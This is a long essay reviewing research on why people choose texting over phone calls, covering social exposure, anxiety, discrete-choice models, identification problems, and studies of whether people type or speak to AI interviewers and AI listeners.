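It is hard to show that people text to avoid exposure, because texting has so often been the cheaper option. Walther describes a study in which Cummings, Lee and Kraut used media richness theory to predict that students who had left home for college would keep up with their school friends mostly by phone and in person. Instead, messages sent by computer were the most common. The researchers kept the theory and suggested that the price of long-distance calls had discouraged students from phoning. They may have been right, but they could not have confirmed this by counting messages.

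Rettie interviewed 32 British mobile phone users at length, half of them women and half over 35. To deal with price, she distinguished them by how they felt about phone calls rather than by how much they texted. Someone who would love to chat but can't afford to sends a lot of texts but is still comfortable on the phone. High prices give people a reason to keep calls short, but they don't explain why someone would feel ill at ease during one. Rettie also had each person's phone bills, a 24-hour communication diary and a collection of their texts, so she didn't have to rely on their own account of what they did.

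Rettie divides the 32 people into two groups: Texters, who prefer to text, and Talkers, who prefer to speak on the phone. Talkers also text, but as a convenient addition to their calls. Texters are uncomfortable on the phone, which Rettie attributes to difficulty presenting themselves as they would like. She argues that texting was a breakthrough for them because it let them enjoy the company of people at a distance, which they could not do on a call. On this account, without texting, they might have had less contact with their friends.

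If texting gives Texters a social life at a distance, they are using a lean medium for more than the routine business it was supposed to suit. This doesn't show that they text about anything equivocal, since "good luck today" is social but unambiguous. Rettie interviewed only thirty-two people, too few to show how common phone aversion is. But the interviews are better evidence than any traffic figure that some people text because they like it, and would keep texting if calls were free.

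Rettie's Texters may dislike being heard, or they may dislike having to answer on the spot, and a call involves both. Recorded voice messages could help separate the two, because senders have time to think but are still heard. A Texter who happily sends voice messages probably minds having to answer on the spot more than being heard.

People can be more open when they are less exposed. One of Madell's students said that messages were less personal than meeting but that some people made them more personal "by opening up a lot". Another suggested that people could say things in a message that would embarrass them face to face. Madell connects this with the British psychologist Michael Argyle's theory that people have a level of intimacy they find comfortable. If one source of intimacy falls, such as eye contact, they can let another rise, such as how much they confess. A scale that ranks media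 from cold to warm would lead one to expect people to be less open in messages than face to face.

A text can also expose its sender later, because it leaves a record that the recipient can show to others. Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie ran a diary study of lying, which Walther also describes. They had used media richness theory to predict that liars would favour rich media. People lied most often by telephone and least often by email, but they lied about as often by instant message as face to face. The researchers concluded that liars avoid media that keep a record. Walther points out that this is hard to reconcile with later findings of widespread lying on dating sites, where everything is in writing. Still, because a message may be kept, someone with something delicate to say has to weigh two kinds of exposure. A man confessing an affair may text so that he doesn't have to see his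 wife's reaction, or call so that she has no message to forward.

### Anxious people and lonely people

If texting appeals to people who find calls an ordeal, it should appeal most to socially anxious people, who worry about how others will judge them. Reid and Reid (2007), in *Text or talk?*, surveyed 158 mobile phone users online and found that it did. Anxious people preferred texting and rated it the better medium for expressive and intimate contact, while lonely people preferred calling and rated texting as less intimate.

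Lonely people and anxious people want different things from a phone. A lonely person may want as much contact as a phone can provide, including the other person's voice, and media richness theory describes that wish quite well. An anxious person may want closeness too, but with less risk of being judged. Averaging across both groups could make it look as if people hardly care whether they text or call, even if nearly everyone in the sample had a strong preference.

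People's beliefs about texting accounted for 36% of the variation in how much they liked it, and for 16% of the variation in how much they liked calls. Once Reid and Reid allowed for these beliefs, anxiety and loneliness mattered much less. They interpret this to mean that anxiety leads people to see texting as a good way to be close, and that this belief leads them to prefer it. But the preference could also come before the belief. Someone who has texted for years because calls frighten them may have come to think of texts as intimate because they had their intimate conversations by text. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

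The result for loneliness is surprising because Reid and Reid had earlier found that texters were lonelier than talkers. The findings may differ because loneliness and anxiety often occur together. If anxiety draws people to texting and many of them are also lonely, texters could be lonelier on average even if loneliness on its own pushes people towards calls. The later study looked at the two separately, so it is the better guide, but a sample of 158 internet volunteers is not enough to settle the matter.

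Madell's questionnaire study is a more serious challenge. It compared social anxiety with how often people used their phones among 362 students in the Teesside area of England, most of them 21 or younger. The correlation with anxiety was −0.07 for both texting and making calls, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Anxious students received slightly fewer calls, perhaps because they had fewer friends to ring them. A group of 37 students with symptoms of social phobia, a more severe fear of scrutiny, texted about as often as the rest.

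The findings may conflict less than they seem to, since Reid and Reid asked what people preferred and Madell asked what they did. An anxious student with three friends may prefer texts and still send fewer than a confident student with thirty. But if anxious students were replacing calls with texts, they should have made fewer calls per text than other students, and Madell's figures show no sign of this. The questionnaire may have missed such a difference because answers ran from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently) and the average for texting was about 3.5, which left little room to record heavier use.

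Madell's own explanation is that the situation matters more than personality. Many of the students' remarks about using messages to get through awkward moments came from the less shy group. A confident man who rings his friends every evening may still text his landlord about late rent. If Madell is right, knowing whether someone is a Texter or a Talker only roughly predicts what they will choose, because the same person may want to be heard in one conversation and not in the next.

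## Why did the earlier evidence hide what was missing?

Control, asynchrony and social exposure were harder to notice in the offices Lengel and Daft studied than they are now that people can text, because each was tied to how quickly a reply came. A manager who wanted a quick answer had to phone or visit, and think aloud while the other person listened. A manager who wanted time to get the wording right could write a letter, but the reply might take days, so hardly anyone could revise a message and still get a quick answer.

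These attributes were bundled, just as the Picturephone's picture came with a high price. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares seven media on eight properties, which makes the bundling easy to see. On the telephone, people hear each other and receive words as they are spoken, but the speaker can't revise in private and the listener can't go back over what was said. A letter is the opposite in all four respects.

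Part of this bundle comes from how conversation works. Clark and Brennan point out that pausing in live talk is risky because the listener may think the speaker has finished, has dropped out or is hinting at something worse. Speakers therefore settle for imperfect wording. Letter writers can take longer over a sentence because nobody sees them pause. The rest of the bundle came from the time paper takes to travel. Texting removed that delay but still let people pause unseen while they wrote.

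### A worked example

The random utility model, a standard method economists use to infer what people value from what they choose, shows how a bundle can mislead a careful researcher. McFadden (2002) recounts in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* how he developed it to predict whether people would travel by car, bus or train. Bates (1983) explains in *Stated Preference* that the model gives each option a value with two parts. The first is the sum of the option's attributes, each multiplied by a weight for how much it matters. The second is random and represents everything the researcher can't observe. The model assumes that people choose the option with the highest total.

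In the most common version, the chance of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference between their values, leaving out the random part:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(value of B − value of A))

The constant e is about 2.718. The chance is 50% if the values are equal, 73% if A is ahead by one point, and 88% if A is ahead by two.

Suppose some people have a delicate matter to discuss. They care a little about richness and a lot about speed, meaning how soon they can get an answer, and they dislike exposure. The true value they place on a medium is 0.5 × richness + 2 × speed − 1.5 × exposure.

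| Medium | Richness | Speed | Exposure | True value | Value if only richness counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Face-to-face | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Text | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Moving from a letter to a call gains these people half a point for richness and two points for speed, and loses them one and a half for exposure, for a net gain of one point. A researcher who studies them before texting exists, and assumes that a medium's value is simply its richness, credits the whole point to richness. The researcher's model still correctly predicts that 73% will choose the phone over a letter and that 88% will choose a meeting over a letter.

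When texting arrives, the richness-only model gives text a value of 1 and the phone a value of 2, so it predicts that 73% of people will choose the phone over text. The true values are 3 for text and 2 for the phone, so only 27% choose the phone. When all four media are available, the model predicts that text will get 8% of the choices, but the actual share is 40%.

The example simplifies a good deal. Quick feedback is part of richness in the theory, so a defender might argue that a text should have a richness score of 1.5. The model would then predict that 62% will phone, which is still far too many. The example also covers only one kind of message, whereas in the theory the value of richness depends on how equivocal the matter is. It gives everyone the same weights, although anxious and lonely people seem to want different things from a phone. It leaves out price, custom and the chance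 to edit. It also gives each medium the same value for senders and receivers, although managers told Lengel and Daft in early interviews that they might send a message through one medium but prefer to receive it through another.

### Why more of the same data would not help

A million more choices between letters, calls and meetings would make the researcher's percentages more precise but wouldn't improve the forecast for texting. Each old medium's scores for richness, speed and exposure are equal to one another, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the old choices equally well. The true weights fit because 0.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 1. A weight of 1 on richness alone also fits, as does a weight of 1 on speed alone, or even on exposure alone, which would mean that people enjoy exposure.

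These models give different values for texting. In each one, the value of a text is 1 plus the weight on speed, so it is 1 if speed doesn't matter and 3 if speed has its true weight of 2. The old choices determine the sum of the three weights but not the weight on speed by itself.

*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) distinguishes this kind of problem from having too few observations. A larger sample makes answers more precise, but an identification problem would remain even with an unlimited sample, because several explanations would fit all the data. Manski adds that researchers can detect a model's failure within the range of cases they observe by testing it, but that failure outside that range is "inherently not detectable" until somebody collects data where the competing models disagree. In the example, that means data on a medium that is fast but not rich.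 A reward model can have the same problem if the answers people compare have bundled attributes.

According to Manski, the old choices may be enough to separate the effects of the attributes if the researcher knows that value is a linear function of the attributes, and the attributes are related to each other by a curve. This doesn't work in the example, because the attributes rise in equal steps. It would also be risky with real media, because the answer could depend on whether the phone scores 2 or 3 for speed, which nobody can measure reliably.

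The attributes of real media were not linked as tightly as those in the example. Lengel and Daft's managers occasionally used telex, which sent typed messages over a wire and was much faster than the post. More data does help when attributes are strongly but not perfectly linked, but Bates warns that observed choices often contain little useful information, so a researcher may need a much larger and more expensive sample. For office media, that sample would have had to include many telexes.

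It is still possible to forecast demand for something new. In the early 1970s, McFadden and his team used surveys of travellers to predict what share of trips to work would be made on BART, the new electric railway in the San Francisco area. The official forecast was about 15%, and the team's was 6.3%. In 1975 the true figure was 6.2%. The method used details such as how many blocks a person lived from a bus stop and how long they would have to wait. These details vary between travellers, which gives a researcher some chance of separating the effect of walking from the effect of waiting. Letters were slow for everyone, so people's choices about them did not offer the same chance to separate the effect of slowness from the effect of writing.

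Still, McFadden says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. If a forecast can be that accurate with some of its weights wrong, the richness-only model's perfect record with old media is weak evidence that richness was what people wanted.

### What would have revealed the missing attributes

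The most direct remedy is to observe choices that include an option separating features that usually occur together. In the example, texting separates speed from richness and exposure, so the researcher can infer from people's choices that speed has a weight of 2. But richness and exposure still have equal scores in all four media, so the researcher can work out only that their combined weight is −1 per step. The researcher might conclude that people dislike richness, when they actually like it slightly and dislike exposure more. To find that out, the researcher needs a medium that is rich but not very exposing, such as a video call in which people can see a friend while keeping their own camera off.

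Some media had separated voice from live exchange before texting became common. Voice mail, which El-Shinnawy and Markus compared with email, carries a voice without a live exchange. Clark and Brennan's comparison includes answering machines, which do the same, and typed conferences between computer terminals, which were live but carried no voice.

El-Shinnawy and Markus distinguish people who set out to leave a recorded message from people who call wanting a conversation, get no answer and have to leave a message instead. A phone system may log both as voice mail, so counting voice mails would not have been enough to show who preferred them.

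Researchers can also separate bundled factors themselves. In *Testing the Interactivity Principle*, Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues point out that comparing meeting with typing usually changes several things at once, because people who type to each other are usually also far apart. Their experiment varied whether partners were in the same place and, for partners at a distance, which cues they could see and hear. Both affected how people communicated, how they judged each other and how well they did the task. A poor result that earlier researchers attributed to typing may therefore have been an effect of distance.

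If an option doesn't exist yet, researchers can describe it and ask people to choose. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada did this in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* for a Japanese railway that was considering more trains with high-grade carriages. Only four of its 26 daily trains had them. Those four cost no more to ride than ordinary trains and were always full, so ticket sales couldn't show how many more people would have taken one. The researchers asked travellers to rank train, bus and car under current conditions and with changes such as 13 high-grade trains a day. They predicted that adding the trains would raise rail's share of trips from about 73% to 77%.

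The same study shows why such answers need careful interpretation. Journeys that cost more often take longer, so actual trips may provide little evidence of how people trade money for time. A survey can vary cost and time separately. The estimated amount business travellers would pay to save an hour was about 1,500 yen based on actual trips, about 400 based on the survey, and 560 based on a model that combined the two. None of these estimates was precise. Morikawa and colleagues also warn that survey answers may be biased, so the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

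An easier method is to ask people why they chose as they did. While preparing their study, Lengel and Daft asked eleven managers about real occasions when they had used each medium and why they had picked it. But the final questionnaire didn't ask for reasons, so someone who wanted a quick answer and someone who wanted to see a colleague's face would have marked the same box.

El-Shinnawy and Markus gave participants a questionnaire and also interviewed each one for 45 to 90 minutes. They learned from the interviews that editing and record-keeping mattered. People may not mention an advantage they have never had to do without, even in an interview. But a researcher who heard even a brief explanation, such as "I phoned because I needed to know by noon," would have learned that the call was about speed.

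### The channel equivalence criticism

Bundling explains why the old evidence couldn't separate the attributes, but not why researchers were slow to look for new ones after email and voice mail arrived. El-Shinnawy and Markus blame channel equivalence, the assumption that a medium is a substitute for an ideal one, usually face-to-face talk. Researchers who assume this compare a new medium with the ideal on the capabilities the two share and overlook anything that only the new medium can do, so the new medium tends to look deficient.

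An email lacks the voice, face and immediate reply of a conversation, but it lets the sender delete a sentence and the recipient skim to the important part and file the rest. Using conversation as the standard leaves out these advantages, and the richness scale has this bias built in. Face-to-face talk gets the highest possible score on all four sources of richness, so another medium could at best equal it.

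The criticism is only partly fair to Daft and Lengel, who did see a use for lean media. But they valued a memo mainly because it was efficient and left out distracting signals, and gave little weight to advantages a conversation can't offer, such as the chance to revise a message before sending it.

El-Shinnawy and Markus suggested judging media on two further dimensions. Functionality is the range of things people can do with messages, such as storing, forwarding and searching them. Adaptability is how far people can fit the medium to their needs.

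A longer list helps, but it can still leave out the attribute that turns out to matter. Clark and Brennan's eight properties include revising and rereading, which face-to-face talk doesn't allow, so their list avoids the bias of the richness scale. Yet they give email and letters the same properties, because neither is live and both allow revising and rereading. The list has no entry for how long a message takes to arrive, which is a few seconds for an email and days for a letter.

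## Does choosing text show that text serves people better?

When someone texts a friend instead of ringing, their choice can reflect an attribute that matters even if researchers left it off their list, because they know the friend, the mood and the subject far better than a researcher does. But people choose a medium before they use it, so their choice depends on how they expect the conversation to go, and they can be wrong about that.

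*It's Surprisingly Nice to Hear You* (Kumar and Epley, 2020) reports three experiments that compared what people expected with what happened.

### Reaching an old friend

In the first experiment, 200 students each thought of a friend they had lost touch with and imagined getting back in contact by phone and by email. Most expected to form a stronger bond by phone, yet 67% said they would rather email. Kumar and Epley then randomly assigned each student to call or email the friend within a week, regardless of preference, so the callers weren't simply the students who were most at ease on the phone.

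| Average rating | Phone | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Expected awkwardness | 6.66 | 4.89 |
| Experienced awkwardness | 5.60 | 5.45 |
| Strength of bond afterwards | 5.27 | 4.62 |

The calls were less awkward than the students had feared and the emails were more awkward than they had expected, so the two were almost equally awkward. The callers also felt closer to their friends than the emailers did. UT Austin News' *Phone Calls Create Stronger Bonds Than Text-Based Communications* reports that a call took about as long as reading and answering an email.

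On average, the students predicted a bond about 1.3 points stronger by phone than by email, roughly twice the difference they later reported. They chose email because they misjudged how awkward a call would be, not because they underrated what it could do for a friendship.

In the third experiment, reported in Reynolds (2020), *Phone calls help create closer bonds than texting*, participants again imagined contacting an old friend. They rated how connected and how awkward they would feel, and marked their preference between phone and email on a seven-point scale. They preferred a medium more when they expected to feel more connected through it, and less when they expected more awkwardness. This fits the idea that fear of awkwardness pushes people towards email, but doesn't prove it, because, as with Reid and Reid's survey, the preference may have come first.

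People who avoid calls also have few chances to find out that they were wrong about them. A student who emails every old friend for ten years never gets the evidence that would change her mind, so even a settled habit doesn't show that she has compared email with calling.

### Voice helped, but video added nothing

In the second experiment, Kumar and Epley had 151 pairs of strangers converse live by text, voice or video. The partners had to get close by asking each other personal questions, such as "Can you describe a time you cried in front of another person?" The participants did not expect the medium to make a difference. But those who talked felt more connected than those who typed, and no more awkward. Pairs who used video felt no closer than pairs who used only voice.

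The theory that richer media are better can explain why voice beat text, but not why video failed to beat voice. The first experiment is also a problem for the view that people choose what serves them best, since two thirds of the students preferred the medium that did less for the friendship.

The strangers were too pessimistic about the conversations in general, not just about those by voice. On nine-point scales, they enjoyed the conversations about a point more than they had predicted and found them one and a half to two points less awkward.

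Kumar and Epley repeated the experiment with 492 new people, some of whom had conversations while others only made predictions. Talking again brought people closer than typing, and adding video again made no difference. People who considered only one medium made much the same prediction whichever medium it was, which helps explain why the strangers had expected no difference. But people who compared all three expected talking to bring them closer than typing. Someone who opens a messaging app without considering a call may therefore overlook a difference they would recognise if asked to compare the two.

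An earlier experiment fits media richness theory better. Sherman, Michikyan and Greenfield (2013), in *The effects of text, audio, video, and in-person communication on bonding*, recruited 58 young women in pairs of close friends. Each pair had four five-minute conversations, on subjects such as planning the ideal party. The women felt closest in person, followed by video, voice and instant messaging, which is the order of richness. But the differences in reported closeness between video and voice, and between voice and messaging, could have been due to chance.

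Sherman and colleagues also filmed the women and counted smiles, laughter, nods and gestures, which fell clearly at every step from meeting in person to messaging. This is weaker evidence than it looks because people can't gesture much while typing, and in the three remote media the women who showed more of these signs did not report feeling closer. Typing is also slower than talking, so five minutes of messages contained less conversation than five minutes of speech. Even so, the average rating for messaging was in the upper half of the scale.

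For video, some people's choices agree with Kumar and Epley's results. *I'm Petting the Laptop, Which Has You Inside It* (2025), an interview study of online friendships, found that participants overwhelmingly preferred voice calls to video calls. Several said video kept them in front of the camera, which limited what they could do while they talked. On voice calls, they could go about their evening and imagine the friend was in the room.

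### How far the findings reach

Only 103 of the 200 students in the first experiment completed the follow-up. If the ones who dreaded the phone had dropped out, calls would look better than they are. Kumar and Epley compared the predictions of students who finished with those of students who didn't, and found no clear difference. If anything, the dropouts had expected a smaller gap in awkwardness between phone and email. This suggests that dread of the phone didn't drive the dropouts, but we don't know how the missing conversations would have gone.

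The first experiment also compared calls with email, not with texting. An email to someone after three years of silence is much like a letter, and the sender may wait days for a reply. The university's press release nevertheless opened with the claim that people too often "send email or text messages" when a call would do more for them. The second experiment did use live text chat, but on a computer and between strangers.

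Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Not such fast friends*, assigned 286 pairs of strangers to meet in person or text on smartphones, and to have either an intimate conversation or small talk. The pairs who texted felt less connected than the pairs who met. But intimate conversation improved on small talk by about as much in both media, so people can become closer over text in the same way as in person. The study did not compare texting with phone calls. In *Digital connection, real bonding* (2025), written chats of under five minutes brought partners closer than writing about the same topic with no exchange. Together, these experiments suggest that text builds closeness, though less than talking in person does.

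A more basic limit is that the researchers set closeness as the goal. The students had to reconnect with a friend, and the strangers had to get to know each other. Kumar and Epley's results show that people often misjudge which medium will bring them closer with little downside. They don't show that people make the same mistake when they have a different goal, such as when a man messages his neighbour to get a noisy party turned down so he can sleep.

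The students' preferences were still informative, because those whom Kumar and Epley happened to assign to their preferred medium felt less awkward than those assigned to the other one. So although the average gap in awkwardness between phone and email was tiny, calls may really have been worse for some students. Reynolds also notes that people differ, and suggests that a voice note might suit a shy person who hates phone calls.

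The preference for typing also varied between studies. In another follow-up, 52 people imagined the personal questions game and said whether they would rather type or talk. They expected talking to be more awkward (4.65 against 3.25 on a nine-point scale) and to create a stronger bond (6.17 against 4.04), but they showed no overall preference. Kumar and Epley suspect that awkwardness mattered less to these people because they did not expect to meet anyone. If so, surveys about imaginary conversations will understate how much people avoid real calls.

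In a pilot study outside the laboratory, Kumar and Epley also asked 256 Americans how they had spent a New Year weekend. Those who spent more time talking felt slightly less lonely (a correlation of −0.18). Time spent on texts, email and social media had no clear relationship with loneliness. The result adds little to the case for phone calls, because more than four fifths of the talking was face to face. People with few friends also have fewer people to talk to, so loneliness could explain the lack of talking as easily as the reverse.

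### Where text does better

The best evidence that text can serve people better comes from survey interviews, where the goal is an accurate answer. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) studied 634 iPhone users who answered 32 questions by text or voice. They randomly assigned each person a medium and either a human or an automated interviewer.

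People who texted gave fewer rounded numbers than people who spoke, and were about half as likely to give the same answer to nearly every question in a series. They also admitted to more embarrassing things. Of those who texted, 46% said they were or had been smokers, compared with 37% of those who spoke, and 25% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 13%. Schober and colleagues could not check these answers, but they cited earlier research in which unrounded and embarrassing answers were more likely to be true.

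Having more time to answer seems to be part of the reason. Among people who texted, slower interviews produced more precise answers, which suggests that some respondents used the pauses to count or look something up. Many were watching television, eating or chatting to someone else, with no sign that their answers suffered. A doctor who needs to know how much a patient drinks might therefore learn more by message than by phone, even though the same pauses make messages a poor way to comfort the patient.

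Text may make it easier to admit a fact but more work to confide something at length, which could reconcile the survey with Leckfor and colleagues' finding that strangers revealed less about themselves by text than in person. The survey respondents only had to type a single character to admit something, whereas the strangers had to tell a story and decide how much of it to write.

A little evidence suggests that text is better for some personal exchanges too. *Mobile Phone Use and Mental Health*, a research review, describes a one-week diary study in which meaningful exchanges by text raised self-esteem compared with calls and face-to-face talk. One week is short, and people may save texting for friends who are good at it.

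Some groups of people may gain more from text than others. Turna, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Real world evidence for altered communication patterns in individuals with autism*, recorded smartphone use for up to four months among 27 autistic adults and 33 others. The autistic adults spent about 2.6 minutes a day in apps for writing, compared with 1.1 minutes for the others, and 3.1 minutes in apps for speaking, compared with 8.2. Both groups spent about the same total time communicating, mostly in apps such as WhatsApp that carry both speech and writing, so the difference covers only a small part of their communication. Time spent in an app also doesn't show whether using it left the autistic adults better off.

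### If exposure costs less than people expect

Expectations can be added to the earlier numerical example, in which people gave a text a value of 3 and a phone call a value of 2 because they disliked exposure. Suppose this dislike is only a forecast, and that once they are on the phone they don't mind being heard. Without the cost of exposure, the values in experience are:

phone = 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 5.0

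text = 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4.5

People still choose text 73% of the time because they decide based on the value they expect, and they lose half a point each time they choose it. If they decided based on the value they experience, about 62% would phone. A researcher who knew every weight behind their choices could predict the 73% perfectly without knowing about this loss.

The phone still turns out better than text if exposure causes some discomfort, as long as the discomfort is below 0.5 a step, a third of the 1.5 that people expect. In Kumar and Epley's first experiment, the gap in awkwardness that students experienced was less than a tenth of the gap they had predicted. But for someone who finds calls as bad as expected, text is still better by a full point, and it would be wrong to advise them to call.

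### Choosing what one does not want

People can also choose badly when they know how things will turn out. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away.

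Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of people scrolling through posts or videos. They treat each user as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other looks ahead and compares the session with whatever else the user could be doing. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the deliberate side decides whether to stay. The user's average net benefit from a session, as the deliberate side would judge it, is:

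net benefit = items wanted × (value of an item − value of the time) − extra items × value of the time

Wanted items are those the user views before having had enough. Their average number is 1 ÷ (1 − q), where q is the chance, after each item, that the user's deliberate side still wants more. Extra items are those the user then views on impulse. Their average number is p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance that an item triggers the urge to see another, a property Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

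Suppose each wanted item is worth 2 points and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Total viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions can grow from five items to nine whether a platform makes its content more interesting or more moreish, but in the second case users lose most of the benefit. The platform can't tell from session length which has happened. In the last row, the visit is worth nothing to the user, who will stop coming if the content becomes any more moreish. The platform would see its most active user's sessions lengthen steadily until that user suddenly deleted the account.

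The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it harms them because it assumes that people want more of whatever they consume, as the host did with the crisps. It would also be wrong to assume that people never want more of what they consume. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a host can safely refill a salad bowl. In one of their examples, content becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish, so users gain at first and lose only when the urge to continue grows too strong.

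The model shows that longer sessions can go with less benefit, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the preferences of a person's deliberate side are their real ones. That is reasonable for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it, but more doubtful for someone who, when deliberating, thinks they should spend every evening on self-improvement.

Kumar and Epley's students were free to pick up the phone but misjudged how a call would go, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' users know on average what a visit will be worth but can't always stop. Telling a student that calls usually go better than people fear might change her choice, but the guest with the crisps already knows he will regret them. A person who texts may be making either mistake or neither, and we can't tell which from the message.

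### Choice, expectation, experience and judgement

Suppose a woman chooses to email a friend she hasn't spoken to for three years because she expects a call to be stilted. If she had phoned, she might have found the experience enjoyable. After trying both for a while, her considered judgement might be that she wants to phone this friend from now on, or that she prefers to write after the children are asleep. Kumar and Epley showed that people can choose a medium because of what they expect, even when they would have a better experience with another.

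The woman's experience of a call doesn't automatically settle which medium served her better. A rating given soon afterward measures how close she felt, but not whether the call was worth giving up her evening or whether she would have liked a letter to keep. Her considered judgement can take these things into account, but it can also be wrong, because she may misremember the call.

After the interview, Schober and colleagues asked people which medium they would want next time, a question that comes close to asking for a considered judgement. Among those with a human interviewer, 84% of the people who had texted chose text, compared with 36% of the people who had spoken. People had been randomly assigned to a medium, so much of this gap probably came from the interview itself. Some of it may have come from differences in who completed the interview. Of those invited to text with a human interviewer,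 72% completed it, compared with 52% of those invited to speak, and people who hate the phone may have been among those who didn't. Still, many of these people would probably have stated the opposite preference if they had been assigned to the other medium.

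## Do people choose channels the same way when they talk to an AI?

A woman who texts bad news to her father can put off hearing his reaction. If she types the same news to an AI assistant, her father isn't there to react, so that reason for typing may be gone. But she may still want to reword a sentence before sending it and to keep people in the next room from hearing.

Talking to a machine may therefore remove one part of social exposure, the listener's judgement, but not the other, being overheard. Asynchrony also changes, because typing to an AI offers most of the speed of a call. The assistant usually starts answering within seconds, but the user can pause halfway through without offending anyone.

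In the earlier numerical example, each step of exposure had a weight of −1.5, and 73% of people chose text over the phone. Suppose the weight halves when people talk to a machine, because nobody at the other end is judging them but bystanders still are. Text is then worth 3.75 points and voice 3.5, so 56% still type. If the same people are alone at home and the weight falls to zero, 62% speak. The weights are invented, but they illustrate why someone might talk to an assistant in the kitchen and type to it on the train.

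### Talking or typing to an AI interviewer

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system interview people in Germany about migration policy. They randomly assigned 1,039 members of online survey panels to a voice interview, a text chat or a choice between the two. Of the 346 who had a choice, 249 (72%) chose text and 97 chose voice. The final sample was 571, because the researchers dropped short interviews and could not match about a quarter of the people to their survey answers.

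| | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) length of a person's answers, in words | 556 | 222 |
| Average words per minute | 52.5 | 21.1 |
| Average length of interview, in minutes | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| People who reported no trouble giving answers | 55.6% | 79.4% |

Most people who could choose between text and voice chose text, though it was slower and more tiring. Answers in the chats got shorter after about the tenth exchange, much more so than in the voice interviews. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that people found text more familiar and easier to get working. People chose before the interviews began, so the trouble that voice users reported can't have directly caused the choice, but many may have expected it. Others may have been somewhere like an open-plan office, where it's awkward to speak aloud. We can't tell from the choice alone which of these reasons applied.

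People may dislike having to answer on the spot even when a machine is asking. In an early trial, some participants said the voice interviewer cut in while they were still thinking. The researchers changed the timing, but in the main study some still complained that its replies came too soon or too late.

Afterwards, Wuttke and colleagues asked whether people would rather have an AI interview or an ordinary questionnaire next time. Those who had chosen voice strongly favoured the AI interview. Many of those who had typed preferred the questionnaire, and so did many who had been given voice without asking for it. People dropped out most often when they had to use voice. The study found that voice suits people who want it, so a developer who surveyed only those who chose it would overestimate how well it suits everyone else.

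Longer answers aren't necessarily better, either. The typed answers had longer sentences and denser wording, and in the iPhone survey by Schober and colleagues, people who texted gave more precise answers. Wuttke and colleagues also warn that their two versions differed in more than the use of speech. The versions used different AI models and interfaces, and only the voice version let either side interrupt, so the figures compare two products and don't isolate the effect of speech.

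In two smaller studies, most people preferred voice, for reasons specific to the task. Sehgal, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, had 17 American doctors and medical students practise difficult conversations with an AI that played a seriously ill patient, once by text and once by voice. Twelve preferred voice because it was more realistic. Many also found that text helped them think about what to say, and one felt less nervous typing because "it's easier to correct yourself", which is striking given that no real patient was there. Four suggested starting with text and moving on to voice. The participants were rehearsing for spoken conversations, so voice had an advantage that it would lack for someone asking about a tax form.

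*A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten students who used virtual-reality headsets to explore a map of friendships and bullying at a school. All ten preferred speaking their commands to typing them. Typing in a headset is awkward, which probably explains much of this preference. But one student also said that texting "forces me to say less of what I want", and some felt less need to polish their words for a machine. If that feeling is common, being able to edit a message may matter less to people with an AI than with a friend.

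### Being judged and being overheard

The students in the headsets also worried about privacy when giving spoken commands in public. Lee and colleagues tested them indoors and did not observe whether they avoided speaking in public, so this is only a stated concern. Still, we would expect it if the part of social exposure that comes from bystanders remains when the listener is a machine.

The evidence about the fear of being judged by the listener is much better. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 1,951 people across three studies recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study.

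On average, people expected the stranger to be 0.8 points more supportive than the AI on a seven-point scale, but also 1.3 points more judgemental. Those who chose the AI expected the stranger to be 1.9 points more judgemental and hardly any more supportive. Those who chose the stranger expected both to be equally judgemental but the stranger to be much more supportive. So some people seem to choose a machine because they fear being judged, much as Rettie's Texters avoid the phone, while others don't seem to have that fear.

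In the second and third studies, people then had a five-minute typed conversation with a randomly assigned partner. They wrote about 29 words a turn to the AI and 21 to a human listener. They may have been matching the length of the replies rather than being more open, since the AI wrote 57 words a turn and the human listeners only 15. A long message can also be less candid than a short one.

The strangers were kinder than people had feared. After talking to one, people rated human listeners 1.2 points less judgemental than before. Ratings of the AI improved by only half a point, so the gap that had driven many people to the AI shrank by about half. Kumar and Epley's students made a similar mistake about phone calls. Some of the appeal of confiding in an AI may come from overestimating how judgemental people are, which a five-minute conversation with a person could correct.

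People who prefer an AI to a stranger might still choose a friend over an AI. In a fourth study, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whom they would talk to about personal issues, without saying that the human would be a stranger. At the start, 82% chose a human and 25% chose an AI, with some choosing both.

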